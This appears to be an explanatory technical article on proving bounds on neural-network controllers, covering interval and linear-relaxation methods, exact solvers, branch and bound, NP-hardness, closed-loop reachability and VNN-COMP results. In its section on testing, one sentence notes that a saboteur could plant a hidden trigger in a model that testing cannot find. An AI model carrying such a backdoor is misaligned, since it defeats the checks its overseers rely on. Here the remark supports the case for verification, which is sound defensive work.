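# Bounding the outputs of learned controllers in advance: which formal guarantees exist and how they are obtained

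## What it means to bound a controller's output in advance

A controller is the part of a system that reads the current state and chooses the next action. It acts on the plant, which is the engineering term for the physical system being controlled, such as a car, an aircraft or a drug pump. Engineers traditionally derive the controller by hand from equations that describe the plant. A learned controller instead comes from training or search, often as a neural network, and nobody has written down the rule it uses to turn states into actions. Bounding its output in advance means establishing, before the system runs, that its actions and their consequences will stay within stated limits.

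The methods come from control theory and from formal methods, the branch of computer science that describes systems mathematically and proves that they have certain properties. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, found 46 peer-reviewed studies from 2020 to mid-2025 that apply formal methods to machine learning in safety-critical settings. They sorted the studies into eight families and found that, across them, the methods have trouble with large models and have had little validation in the real world.

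Adaptive cruise control is a common small example in this literature. The car being controlled, called the "ego" car, holds its driver's chosen speed when the road is clear and keeps a safe distance from a slower car ahead. The state is six numbers, the position, speed and acceleration of each car, and the action is one number, the acceleration that the controller commands. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, trained a neural network for this job, with five layers of 20 neurons each. Each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The network issues a new command every 0.1 seconds, its control period. Each command changes the gap to the car ahead, and the new gap is part of the network's next input, so the controller and plant form a closed loop. A network studied by itself is "open loop".

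Controllers can be learned in several ways. In imitation, a program adjusts the controller until it reproduces recorded behaviour, as in *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data* (2019). In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the program shifts it towards actions that earned more. Genetic programming produces programs or formulas by selection, recombination and mutation. Swarms are a borderline case, since a person may well have written the rule that each robot follows, but the group's behaviour arises from interactions between many robots and is not specified in any single rule. In all these cases, an engineer cannot determine the worst thing the system might do just by inspecting it.

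### Three kinds of limit

The simplest limit restricts only the action's value, for example by requiring the command to lie between −1 and 1. A response limit restricts the action in a given situation, so the command might have to be negative whenever the gap is under 20 metres and shrinking. An outcome limit restricts what the plant does as a result, for example by requiring that the gap never fall below the safe distance.

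A limit on the output's value can be enforced with one line of code. Replacing the network's output u with max(−1, min(1, u)) keeps the result in [−1, 1] for every network and every input. The cruise-control example in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (2022) restricts the commanded acceleration to this range.

Now suppose that one unit means 1 m/s² and that the ego car approaches at 26 m/s, closing the gap at 10 m/s. Full braking needs v²/2b metres to remove a closing speed v, where b is the strongest braking available, so here it needs 50 metres. If the gap is 40 metres, the ego car hits the car ahead at about 4.5 m/s even when it brakes as hard as the limit permits. If the gap is 60 metres, full braking would prevent the collision, but a controller that keeps commanding 0, which the limit also permits, hits the car ahead after six seconds. *Provably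 Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) shows that an emergency stop still avoids the collision while 2b × gap ≥ (relative speed)². The outcome therefore depends on choosing the right permitted command early enough.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analyzes an emergency-braking network that takes synthetic camera images as input and must stop a car before it reaches an obstacle. The network's last layer clamps the braking command to [0, 1]. Earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. In 3,868 of them, simulation had found no crash but analysis had found no proof of safety, even though the clamp applied in every one. The clamp helps a little, because it ensures that no command can be worse than zero braking. *Closing the Loop* uses that fact to prove safety, without looking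 inside the network, in any cell where drag alone would stop the car in time.

Proving a response limit requires an analysis of the network, while proving an outcome limit also requires an analysis of the plant. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the same distinction between input-output and input-outcome relations, and point out that the latter cannot be established without a model of the environment. Outcome limits are harder to prove but can be easier to specify. For a car that steers by camera, a response limit would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, whereas an outcome limit can require a minimum distance from every object. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, therefore recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system rather than writing an exact specification for the learned component.

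### The four parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee about outcomes consists of a specification, a set of assumed starting conditions and disturbances, a model of the plant, and an argument that connects them. The cruise-control benchmark of Akinwande and colleagues contains a concrete example of each.

The specification states the limit as a condition that is either true or false of the system. Here it requires the gap to be at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds times the ego car's speed, at every step for 5 seconds. At 30 m/s, the minimum gap is 52 metres.

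The lead car starts anywhere from 90 to 110 metres along the road, at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the ego car starts at 10 to 11 metres, at 30 to 30.2 m/s. Both have zero initial acceleration. The set of disturbances contains only zero, so the guarantee does not cover a gust of wind or an error in the radar reading.

The model of the plant gives the next state from the present one:

x(t+1) = x(t) + δ · (F(x(t)) + B·u(x(t)) + ε(t))

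Here x is the state, δ the time step of 0.1 seconds, F the plant's own motion, u the network, B a matrix that specifies which parts of the state the command acts on, and ε the disturbance. In this benchmark F includes air drag and a lead car that brakes with a commanded deceleration of 2 m/s².

The argument must show that the system avoids the forbidden states at each of the 50 steps, for every permitted starting state and every permitted disturbance. The paper's program found such an argument in half a second.

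Changing one of the other three parts can also change the verdict. Tran and colleagues used the same distance rule and a network of the same size, but they started the cars about 60 metres apart and made the lead car brake at 5 m/s². With a simplified linear model of the plant, their tool proved that the rule holds when the lead car starts at 27 to 30 m/s, but found violations between 24 and 27 m/s. (A violation here means a gap shorter than the rule allows, which need not be a crash.) When they added a small friction term, the tool found violations in every speed band, including those it had just proved safe. At 30 m/s, this friction takes only about 0.045 m/s² off a car's acceleration once the motion settles. Tran and colleagues attribute the new violations to the network having been trained on the linear model. That is plausible, but the second model also ran in continuous time instead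 of in steps, so friction was not the only change. Either way, the first proof was correct for its own model but did not hold for a slightly different one.

Seshia and colleagues divide the parts differently, into a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that the environment is modelled to make assumptions about it explicit. *Sciduction* (2012) warns that, in verifying ordinary hardware and software, specifications are rarely complete and a wrong model of the environment lets bugs through.

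### Proved, refuted or undecided

There are infinitely many permitted starting states, so a program cannot follow them one at a time and computes with sets of states instead. The reachable set is all the states the system can reach from the starting states. It is usually too complicated to compute exactly, so most tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set such as a box that contains every state the system can reach and perhaps some states it cannot reach.

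Suppose the true margin above the safe distance never drops below 2 metres. If a tool computes a range of 0.5 to 15 metres that is guaranteed to contain every true margin, it has proved that the cars keep the safe distance. If looser arithmetic gives −1 to 15 metres, the tool has neither proved this nor found a violation, since the negative values may belong to states that the cars can never reach.

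A method is sound if it never reports a limit as proved when the system can break it. Soundness alone does not make a method useful, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the limit or finds a counterexample, which is an input or starting state from which the system breaks the limit.

Tran and colleagues built both an exact and an over-approximate method into their tool. The exact method is sound and complete, and returns either "safe" or "unsafe" with counterexamples. It is slow, and for closed loops it works only with linear plants and certain kinds of network. The over-approximate method is sound but not complete. When its computed set touches the forbidden region, the tool runs 1,000 random simulations to look for a real violation. If it finds none, it reports "unknown", which means the system may still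 be safe.

### Why tests do not give a bound

Testing 1,000 values of each of five inputs means checking 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, combinations, which takes about 32 years at a million per second. The cruise-control network is easier to test than most because two of its five inputs, the set speed and the desired time gap, are constants. That leaves 10⁹ combinations, which take about 17 minutes. But this covers only single decisions. Testing an outcome limit at the same resolution means varying the position and speed of both cars, which gives 10¹² starting states, and following each for 50 steps. At a million steps per second, that takes about a year and a half.

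And the grid, once finished, still has gaps. Write r(z) for the rule that each neuron applies, max(0, z). Three neurons are enough to build the function

h(x) = [r(x − a) − 2r(x − a − w) + r(x − a − 2w)] / w

which is zero everywhere except between a and a + 2w, where it climbs to 1 and falls back. If the test points lie 0.001 apart and w is 0.0004, the whole spike fits between two neighbouring points and every test passes. Training has no particular reason to produce so neat a spike. Still, as Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note, trained networks can respond wrongly to very slight changes in their inputs.

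Testing a controller on a grid of inputs can prove a bound on its output if we also bound how far the output can move between grid points. If the largest command on the grid is 0.9, and the command at any other input differs by at most 0.05 from the command at the nearest grid point, then no command exceeds 0.95. Tran and Xiang describe a method that works this way, using a quantity called maximal sensitivity. However, the sensitivity bound has to be derived from the network's weights, which is itself verification.

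Testing can also support a statistical claim. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, which suggests a low failure rate on similar roads. That inference no longer holds if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. It is even weaker against an opponent, who does not choose inputs at random. A saboteur could even give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find by testing.

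### Where the difficulty comes from

A network is hard to analyze partly because an engineer can't read its weights the way they can follow the branches of a hand-written program and see what each is for. The number of cases in an exact analysis can also grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Each of the 100 neurons in the cruise controller either passes its sum on or outputs zero, which allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) notes that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network. Over-approximation avoids much of this computation but gives looser bounds, and in a closed loop the looseness from one step enters the next and compounds.

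The last difficulty is stating the limit formally, which would remain a problem even with unlimited computing power. A safe following distance is easy to express in symbols, but Dalrymple and colleagues ask how one would formalise the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

### How strong a guarantee can be

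*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes constraints that always hold from those that hold with a stated probability and those that a method only encourages, for instance by keeping the average violation low. According to the paper, limits on commands are typically strict, while limits on the plant's state may be soft. This fits the cruise controller, where clipping is enough to bound the command and all the difficulty lies in bounding the gap. Strict guarantees also differ in how long they last and in whether the proof covers the network itself or a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed command at run time and replaces it if it would break the limit.

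| Strength of guarantee | What it promises for the cruise controller | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, fixed time | From every listed starting state, the distance rule holds for 5 seconds | Everything after 5 seconds |
| All cases, all time | From every state where 2b × gap ≥ (relative speed)², the cars never collide | Other starting states, and brakes weaker than b |
| Enforced at run time | The safety filter replaces any command that would break the limit | States from which no command is safe, and poorer driving when the filter steps in often |
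| Stated probability | At each step the rule holds with probability at least 0.999 | At ten steps a second, as much as one violation every 100 seconds on average |
| On average | The expected total violation per trip stays below a set amount | A rare disastrous trip that many good ones offset |

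## Computing limits on a network's output over a set of inputs

To prove a response limit, an engineer picks a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, then shows that every input in X gives an output in Y. X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable, and Y is usually defined by linear inequalities. For the cruise controller, X might contain every situation in which the gap is between 10 and 20 metres and shrinking at 1 to 10 m/s, and Y might contain every command below zero.

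Tools usually restate a limit on a network's output as a requirement that some function F be positive. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the task as showing that F(x) > 0 for every input x in a box. If the output y must stay below 1.1, for example, then F(x) = 1.1 − y(x). A program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on F can stop as soon as that bound is above zero, without finding F's exact minimum.

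A network with one input and two neurons is enough to compare the methods:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1

Each neuron in the cruise controller applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The true range of y is easy to find by hand. When x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and y equals x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. When x is positive, y equals (x + 1) − x, which is 1. So y always lies in [0, 1]. Networks with thousands of neurons need automatic methods, which differ in how close they come to the true range and how long they take.

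### Interval propagation

The method that requires the least computation passes a range of numbers through the network instead of a single number. In the example, x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so ReLU(x + 1) does too. The other neuron receives x, which lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1]. Since y is the first neuron's output minus the second's, the method bounds y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

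For a layer that computes Wx + b from inputs between l and u, the program splits the weights W into their positive part W⁺ and their negative part W⁻. The lower limit is then W⁺l + W⁻u + b, and the upper limit is W⁺u + W⁻l + b. ReLU never decreases, so the program applies it to both limits. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

The result is sound but three times as wide as the true range. For y to be −1, ReLU(x + 1) would have to be 0, which requires x = −1, and ReLU(x) would have to be 1, which requires x = 1. Interval propagation allows this combination because it stores a separate range for each neuron and ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. In a deep network, each layer's ranges are computed from the loose ranges of the layer before, so the final range is often too wide to prove anything.

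### Linear relaxation

The remedy is to keep a formula in x for each neuron instead of two numbers. Weighted sums are already linear, so they need no approximation. Only the ReLUs do, and a linear relaxation bounds each one between two straight lines.

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron's output is exactly z. If u is at most 0, the output is exactly 0. A neuron of either sort is "stable" over X and adds no error. If z can have either sign, the neuron is "unstable", and the program uses these lines:

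αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

In the example, ReLU(x + 1) is stable and equals x + 1. ReLU(x) is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, so it lies between αx and (x + 1)/2. To find a lower limit on y, the program subtracts the upper line:

y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0

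For an upper limit it subtracts the lower line:

y ≤ (x + 1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x ≤ 2 − α

With α = 1, the lower line is x itself and the method gives [0, 1], the true range. With α = 0, the lower line is flat and the upper limit is 2, no better than with interval propagation. Proving y < 1.1 requires a slope α above 0.9.

The right slope for the lower line depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron. If the network added the two neurons instead of subtracting them, the lower limit on the sum would be −α, so α = 0 would give the true minimum of 0 and α = 1 would give −1. Choosing the lower line that leaves the least area under the upper one takes only the neuron itself into account, and it doesn't settle the choice here because both slopes leave an area of 1.

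Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN, the best-known method of this family, in 2018. It works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with one of its two lines. To compute a lower limit, it uses the lower line where the neuron's weight in the formula is positive and the upper line where the weight is negative. When it reaches the inputs, it has one linear formula that lies below F everywhere in X. It minimizes that formula by setting each input to the lower end of its range if the coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative. The lines for an unstable neuron depend on l and u, the bounds on that neuron's own sum, so CROWN first has to compute those bounds in the same way, layer by layer.

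A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts every slope by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. In the example the upper limit is 2 − α, so the search moves α towards 1. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound limit, so a search that stops early still gives a correct limit, though a looser one than it could have found.

Some tools use zonotopes, which are boxes sheared and combined so that several quantities can share a source of uncertainty. A common zonotope rule bounds an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, which here are x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. This gives y a range of [0, 1.5], which is tighter than the interval result because the zonotope records that both neurons depend on x, but looser than the result from the best pair of lines.

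Researchers have also tried relaxing many neurons jointly. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, reports that existing linear and semidefinite relaxations leave large gaps between the computed and exact limits, and that a formulation with no gap is NP-hard to solve. The paper's relaxation lies between them. In its experiments, the limits were consistently tighter than the standard semidefinite method's and often exact.

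### Exact encodings

An exact method encodes the ReLU without approximation and uses a general-purpose solver. An SMT solver, for example, decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The engineer writes the network as conditions and adds the requirements that x lies in X and the output lies outside Y. If the conditions contradict each other, no counterexample exists and the limit holds. Otherwise, the solver returns an x in X whose output lies outside Y.

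A ReLU with input z outputs z if z is at least 0 and outputs 0 otherwise, so each ReLU creates two cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an algorithm designed to avoid trying every combination of these cases. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear conditions, and at first lets each neuron's input and output vary independently. When the simplex method finds a solution, Reluplex identifies neurons whose output does not match their input and repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only if that neuron keeps needing repair.

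Suppose we ask whether y can reach 1.5 in the example. Simplex might return x = 0.5, with ReLU(x + 1) set to 1.5 and ReLU(x) set to 0. These values satisfy the linear conditions, but ReLU(0.5) is 0.5, not 0. Correcting this value lowers y to 1, and further attempts fail in the same way, so Reluplex eventually splits on the sign of x. Since y is 1 when x is at least 0 and below 1 when x is negative, this proves that y cannot reach 1.5.

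Mixed-integer programming is an alternative that expresses the choice as a variable d, which must be 0 or 1. Writing a for the output of ReLU(x), the conditions in the example are:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ d, a ≤ x + 1 − d

Setting d = 1 forces a = x and allows only x ≥ 0, while setting d = 0 forces a = 0 and allows only x ≤ 0. These are the two halves of the ReLU. A mixed-integer solver starts from a linear relaxation, in which d can take any value between 0 and 1, and tightens it by fixing one variable at a time. In this relaxation, adding the last two conditions gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2, the same upper line as before. The relaxation is slightly better than CROWN's because it keeps both a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x, while CROWN uses only one lower line. However, solving a linear program at every step is much slower than multiplying matrices.

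Li and colleagues argue that SMT and mixed-integer methods scale poorly mainly because they make little use of graphics processors (GPUs). Newer tools still use these techniques. NeuralSAT, for example, records each combination of neuron states it finds to be impossible and skips every later case that contains that combination, a technique borrowed from SMT solvers.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines quickly computed bounds with case splitting. The program first bounds the output over all of X. If the bound doesn't prove the limit, the program searches for a counterexample, usually by starting at some input in X and moving it in small steps that bring the output closer to a violation. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two and treats each part the same way. It returns "proved" once it has proved every part, "refuted" if it finds an input in any part that violates the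 limit, and "unknown" if time runs out.

Splitting the example at x = 0 helps interval propagation a little. On [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is always 0, and the method gives [0, 1]. On [0, 1], it subtracts [0, 1] from [1, 2] and gives [0, 2]. The combined range is [0, 2], which excludes the impossible negative values but still includes impossible values above 1. Cutting [0, 1] into pieces of width w gives a range of [1 − w, 1 + w] on each piece. Proving that y ≤ 1.01 therefore takes 100 pieces, and no finite number of pieces is enough to prove that y ≤ 1.

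Linear relaxation needs only one split, at zero. Both neurons are stable on each side, so every formula is exact and the program gets the true range. A program that keeps splitting until no neuron is unstable is complete because each remaining case is a linear problem.

Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them. Dividing each of five inputs into 100 pieces already gives 10¹⁰ boxes, and an image has thousands of inputs. For large ReLU networks, most tools instead split on the neurons, assuming that a neuron's sum is positive in one branch and negative in the other. But this cuts X along an irregular surface, so the resulting parts are no longer boxes.

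The β in α,β-CROWN, currently the most successful tool, refers to a way around this. Take the branch of the example in which x ≤ 0, so that y = x + 1. A program that still looked at the whole box [−1, 1] would get an upper limit of 2. In this branch, though, −βx is never negative for any β ≥ 0, so the program may add it:

y ≤ x + 1 − βx = 1 + (1 − β)x

At β = 1 the upper limit is 1, even over the whole box. The program adjusts one such β for each split, along with the slopes, without having to describe the irregular region. The same method works for a neuron many layers deep, although in one variable it would be simpler to shrink the box. The arithmetic is the same for every branch, so a GPU can process tens of thousands of branches at once, according to Li and colleagues.

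### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

The proof that the exact problem is NP-complete turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and solving it means finding values for the variables that make every clause true. Thousands of other problems reduce to 3-SAT, and no known method solves it quickly in all cases.

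Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. One neuron can evaluate the clause above:

1 − ReLU(q − p − r)

This is 0 when q is true and p and r are both false, the only case in which the clause is false, and 1 in every other case. The network's first output is the sum of the values of all n clauses minus (n − 1), so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

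The inputs might still take values such as 0.5, which mean neither true nor false. Two more neurons for each variable rule this out. The expression ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and the network's second output adds up these expressions. A verifier can then try to prove that no input makes the first output at least 1 while the second is at most 0. A counterexample solves the puzzle, and a proof shows that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, so the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT. The problem is also in NP, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once. The search for a counterexample is therefore NP-complete.

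The network in this argument has only one hidden layer, so restricting controllers to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty. But the result concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often hard cases occur in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark that encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, in networks of the same size. Three tools settled all 100 formulas, and the others settled between 10 and 59.

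For trained networks, the number of unstable neurons is a better guide to difficulty. Another benchmark in the same competition, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The winning tool settled 171 of the benchmark's 220 instances, while PyRAT, another strong tool, settled only 77. Difficulty also depends on the margin between the limit to be proved and the true maximum. In the two-neuron example, interval propagation proves y ≤ 2 without splitting, and a slope of 0.5 proves y ≤ 1.5. Only limits close to the true maximum of 1 require more work.

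### ACAS Xu: from days to seconds

The field's oldest standard test comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In a research prototype, 45 small networks replace the system's large lookup table, with one network for each combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The prototype issues the advisory with the lowest score.

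Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and used them to test Reluplex. One requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each takes 186 queries. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

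The competition now allows 116 seconds for each query, so the whole set fits into six hours. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 queries, proving 139 and refuting 47. One of them, nnenum, ran without a GPU, so better algorithms must account for a good part of the progress, although its computer had 64 processor cores. The same check is step 6 of a worked project in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a MathWorks tutorial for the 2026 release of MATLAB.

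The 47 refutations show that training alone did not give these networks the properties their designers wrote down. Each refutation includes a specific encounter that an engineer can inspect. The 139 proofs cover only response limits and don't establish that two aircraft will stay apart.

### The verification competition

Researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits usually add up to no more than six hours. The organizers run every tool themselves on rented computers of equal cost. In 2025, tool authors chose their settings before the organizers published the final test sets.

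A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and "unknown" earns nothing. A wrong answer loses 150 points, so a tool needs fifteen correct answers to offset it. If two tools disagree, the one claiming a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. The best tool on each benchmark receives a score of 100 and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark of 12 instances counts as much as one of 1,080. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it, and the other benchmarks form an extended track.

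In 2025 seven tools completed the competition. On the 16 benchmarks of the regular track, Kaulen and colleagues report these results:

| Place | Tool | Score | Settled | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2,575 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2,437 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1228.4 | 2,092 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| 4 | CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 926 | 946 |
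| 5 | NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 747 | 354 |
| 6 | nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 810 | 786 |
| 7 | SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 1,122 | 317 |

The "proved" column means different things in different rows. SobolBox relies on sampling, so its positive verdicts are well-informed guesses, and NNV supplements its exact analysis with a statistical method that scales to larger networks. NNV placed fifth when the organizers checked counterexamples strictly, but nnenum overtook it when they allowed a small rounding tolerance.

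The per-benchmark results for the regular track add up to 2,699 instances, and α,β-CROWN, the winner, settled about 95% of them. The 124 it left open all involve image classifiers. The 95% figure would be a poor estimate for networks in general because it depends on the mix of benchmarks. Two-fifths of the instances come from one benchmark of small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled all of these. Without that benchmark, its share falls to 92%. However, two of the image sets exclude every case that plain CROWN could already prove, which makes them harder than a random selection of images.

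Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear relaxation with branch and bound, run on GPUs. The next competition, held in Lisbon in July 2026, is consistent with this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN again first, the newcomer Vibecheck second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances.

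Vibecheck combines most of the methods described here, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a GPU. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. This suggests that the techniques are documented well enough for a small team to reimplement them quickly. However, a high place in a competition is weaker evidence that a tool is sound than examining its code.

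The 2026 competition also included a much simpler program, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, applies CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if these steps are inconclusive. It came ninth even without splitting. Konstantin Kaulen wrote it partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy to distinguish between good tools.

A new version of the competition's specification language also lets engineers state properties that relate several networks, or several runs of one network. Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark that compares two runs to check whether ACAS Xu networks respond monotonically to their inputs, and another with 50 instances for nonlinear adaptive cruise control.

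### Network size and the size of the input set

The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its instances. This doesn't mean that a tool can now bound any network of that size. An instance starts from a single photograph and lets some of its pixel values change. In the easiest cases only one pixel changes, and in the hardest all 150,528 values can. The number of parameters turns out to predict very little without the size of X:

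| Networks | Parameters | Input set X | Settled by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel value of one image can move by 1/255 | 125 of 200 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025 degrees | 99 of 100 |
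| VGG-16 | 138 million | From one pixel of one image to all of them | 18 of 18 |

The transformers have about two thousand times fewer parameters than VGG-16, yet far more of their instances remained unresolved, partly because easy images were filtered out of that benchmark. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound between straight lines than a ReLU is. But for any network, the difficulty also depends directly on the size of X. When X is tiny, most neurons keep the same sign throughout it, and the network behaves almost like a linear formula. As X grows, more neurons become unstable, the lines around each of them lie further apart, and the number of branches multiplies.

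This limitation matters less for an image classifier, where the usual question is whether a slight change to one picture can alter its label. A controller needs a limit that holds over every state in which it may operate, so a proof about the neighborhoods of 18 states would be of little use. The controllers that engineers can bound over such wide ranges have therefore tended to be small, like those of ACAS Xu.

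A controller that steers by camera has a large input and must work everywhere, both of which can make its outputs hard to bound. One of the 2025 benchmarks reduces the input for a controller that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It places a second network in front of the controller to generate the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that represent variations in the scene. The combined network has 203,000 parameters, but six of the seven tools settled all 60 instances. The proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, so they don't apply to images with a shadow or tyre mark that it cannot generate.

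## Bounding controller and plant together over a fixed time

Proving an outcome limit means bounding the network and the plant together. Reachability analysis does this by following a whole set of states forward in time. For the cruise controller, the program starts with the box of permitted starting states and repeats three steps for each control period of 0.1 seconds:

1. Bound the network's output over the current set of states.
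2. Hold the command constant, as the real controller does, and compute a set that contains every state the plant can reach during the period.
3. Compare this set with the forbidden states. If they don't overlap, take the states possible at the end of the period as the new current set.

If fifty rounds pass without an overlap, the distance rule is guaranteed to hold for 5 seconds. Some specifications instead require the plant to reach a goal, in which case the computed set must lie entirely inside the goal at the required time. The result covers only the period analyzed, and proofs without a time limit need other methods.

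### How small errors compound

A plant with a single state x shows how quickly looseness grows from one round to the next. The state moves by the amount commanded, so the next state is x' = x + u. The controller commands u = −0.5x, which halves the state at every step. From anywhere in [−1, 1], ten steps bring the state to within a thousandth of zero.

With intervals, if x lies in [−1, 1], then u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding the two ranges puts x' in [−1.5, 1.5]. The next round gives [−2.25, 2.25], and the width keeps growing by a factor of 1.5 each round. Every step is sound, but after ten rounds the computed set is useless because it is about 58 times as wide as the starting set and 59,000 times as wide as the true one.

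The value 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5 at the same time, but the controller outputs 0.5 only when x = −1. Interval propagation introduces the same kind of error inside a network, though here the error recurs at every control period.

The remedy is again to keep the formula. If the program records that u = −0.5x, it can add the terms before computing any range, and it gets x' = 0.5x exactly. For a real network, linear relaxation bounds u between two lines in x. If these bounds place u within 0.02 of −0.5x, then x' is within 0.02 of 0.5x, so whenever |x| ≤ r, |x'| ≤ 0.5r + 0.02. After ten steps the bound is about 0.041, and it levels off at 0.04 because each step halves the previous bound before adding 0.02.

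CROWN-Reach, a closed-loop tool built on α,β-CROWN, works this way, inserting CROWN's linear bounds symbolically into its description of the plant (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Another option is to bound several steps together. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) write the network and plant as a mixed-integer program with one copy for each time step, constrained so that the state leaving one step is the state entering the next. Because the program grows with every step included, they bound the first 47 steps of a 50-step problem in four blocks of ten and one of seven.

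Splitting the starting set also helps, though less efficiently. In the example, cutting [−1, 1] into N equal pieces makes each piece N times narrower, but intervals still widen each one 58-fold over ten steps. It takes 58 pieces to show that the state is within [−1, 1] at the tenth step, and about 6,400 to show that it is within 0.01 of zero. With several state variables, the counts for each variable multiply together, although a computer can process many pieces in parallel.

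### The shapes of sets

A box needs only two numbers per variable, but it can't represent how variables depend on each other. For example, the state of a weight on a spring consists of its position and velocity. With suitable scaling, this state moves in a circle as the weight oscillates, so a square of starting states rotates. After an eighth of a turn, the smallest upright box around the square is √2 times as wide. Replacing the set with such a box every eighth of a turn gives a box 16 times as wide after a full turn, although the true set is back where it started. Engineers call this growth the wrapping effect.

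A zonotope avoids it. This shape consists of all points

c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + … + ξₘgₘ, with each ξ between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and each g is a direction in which the set extends. To rotate the set, or apply any other linear map, the program applies the map to c and to every g, with no error at all. The state and the command can also share the same ξ's, which preserves the dependence between them. Unstable neurons and nonlinear plants each add new directions, and tools have to merge some of them from time to time, which loosens the set.

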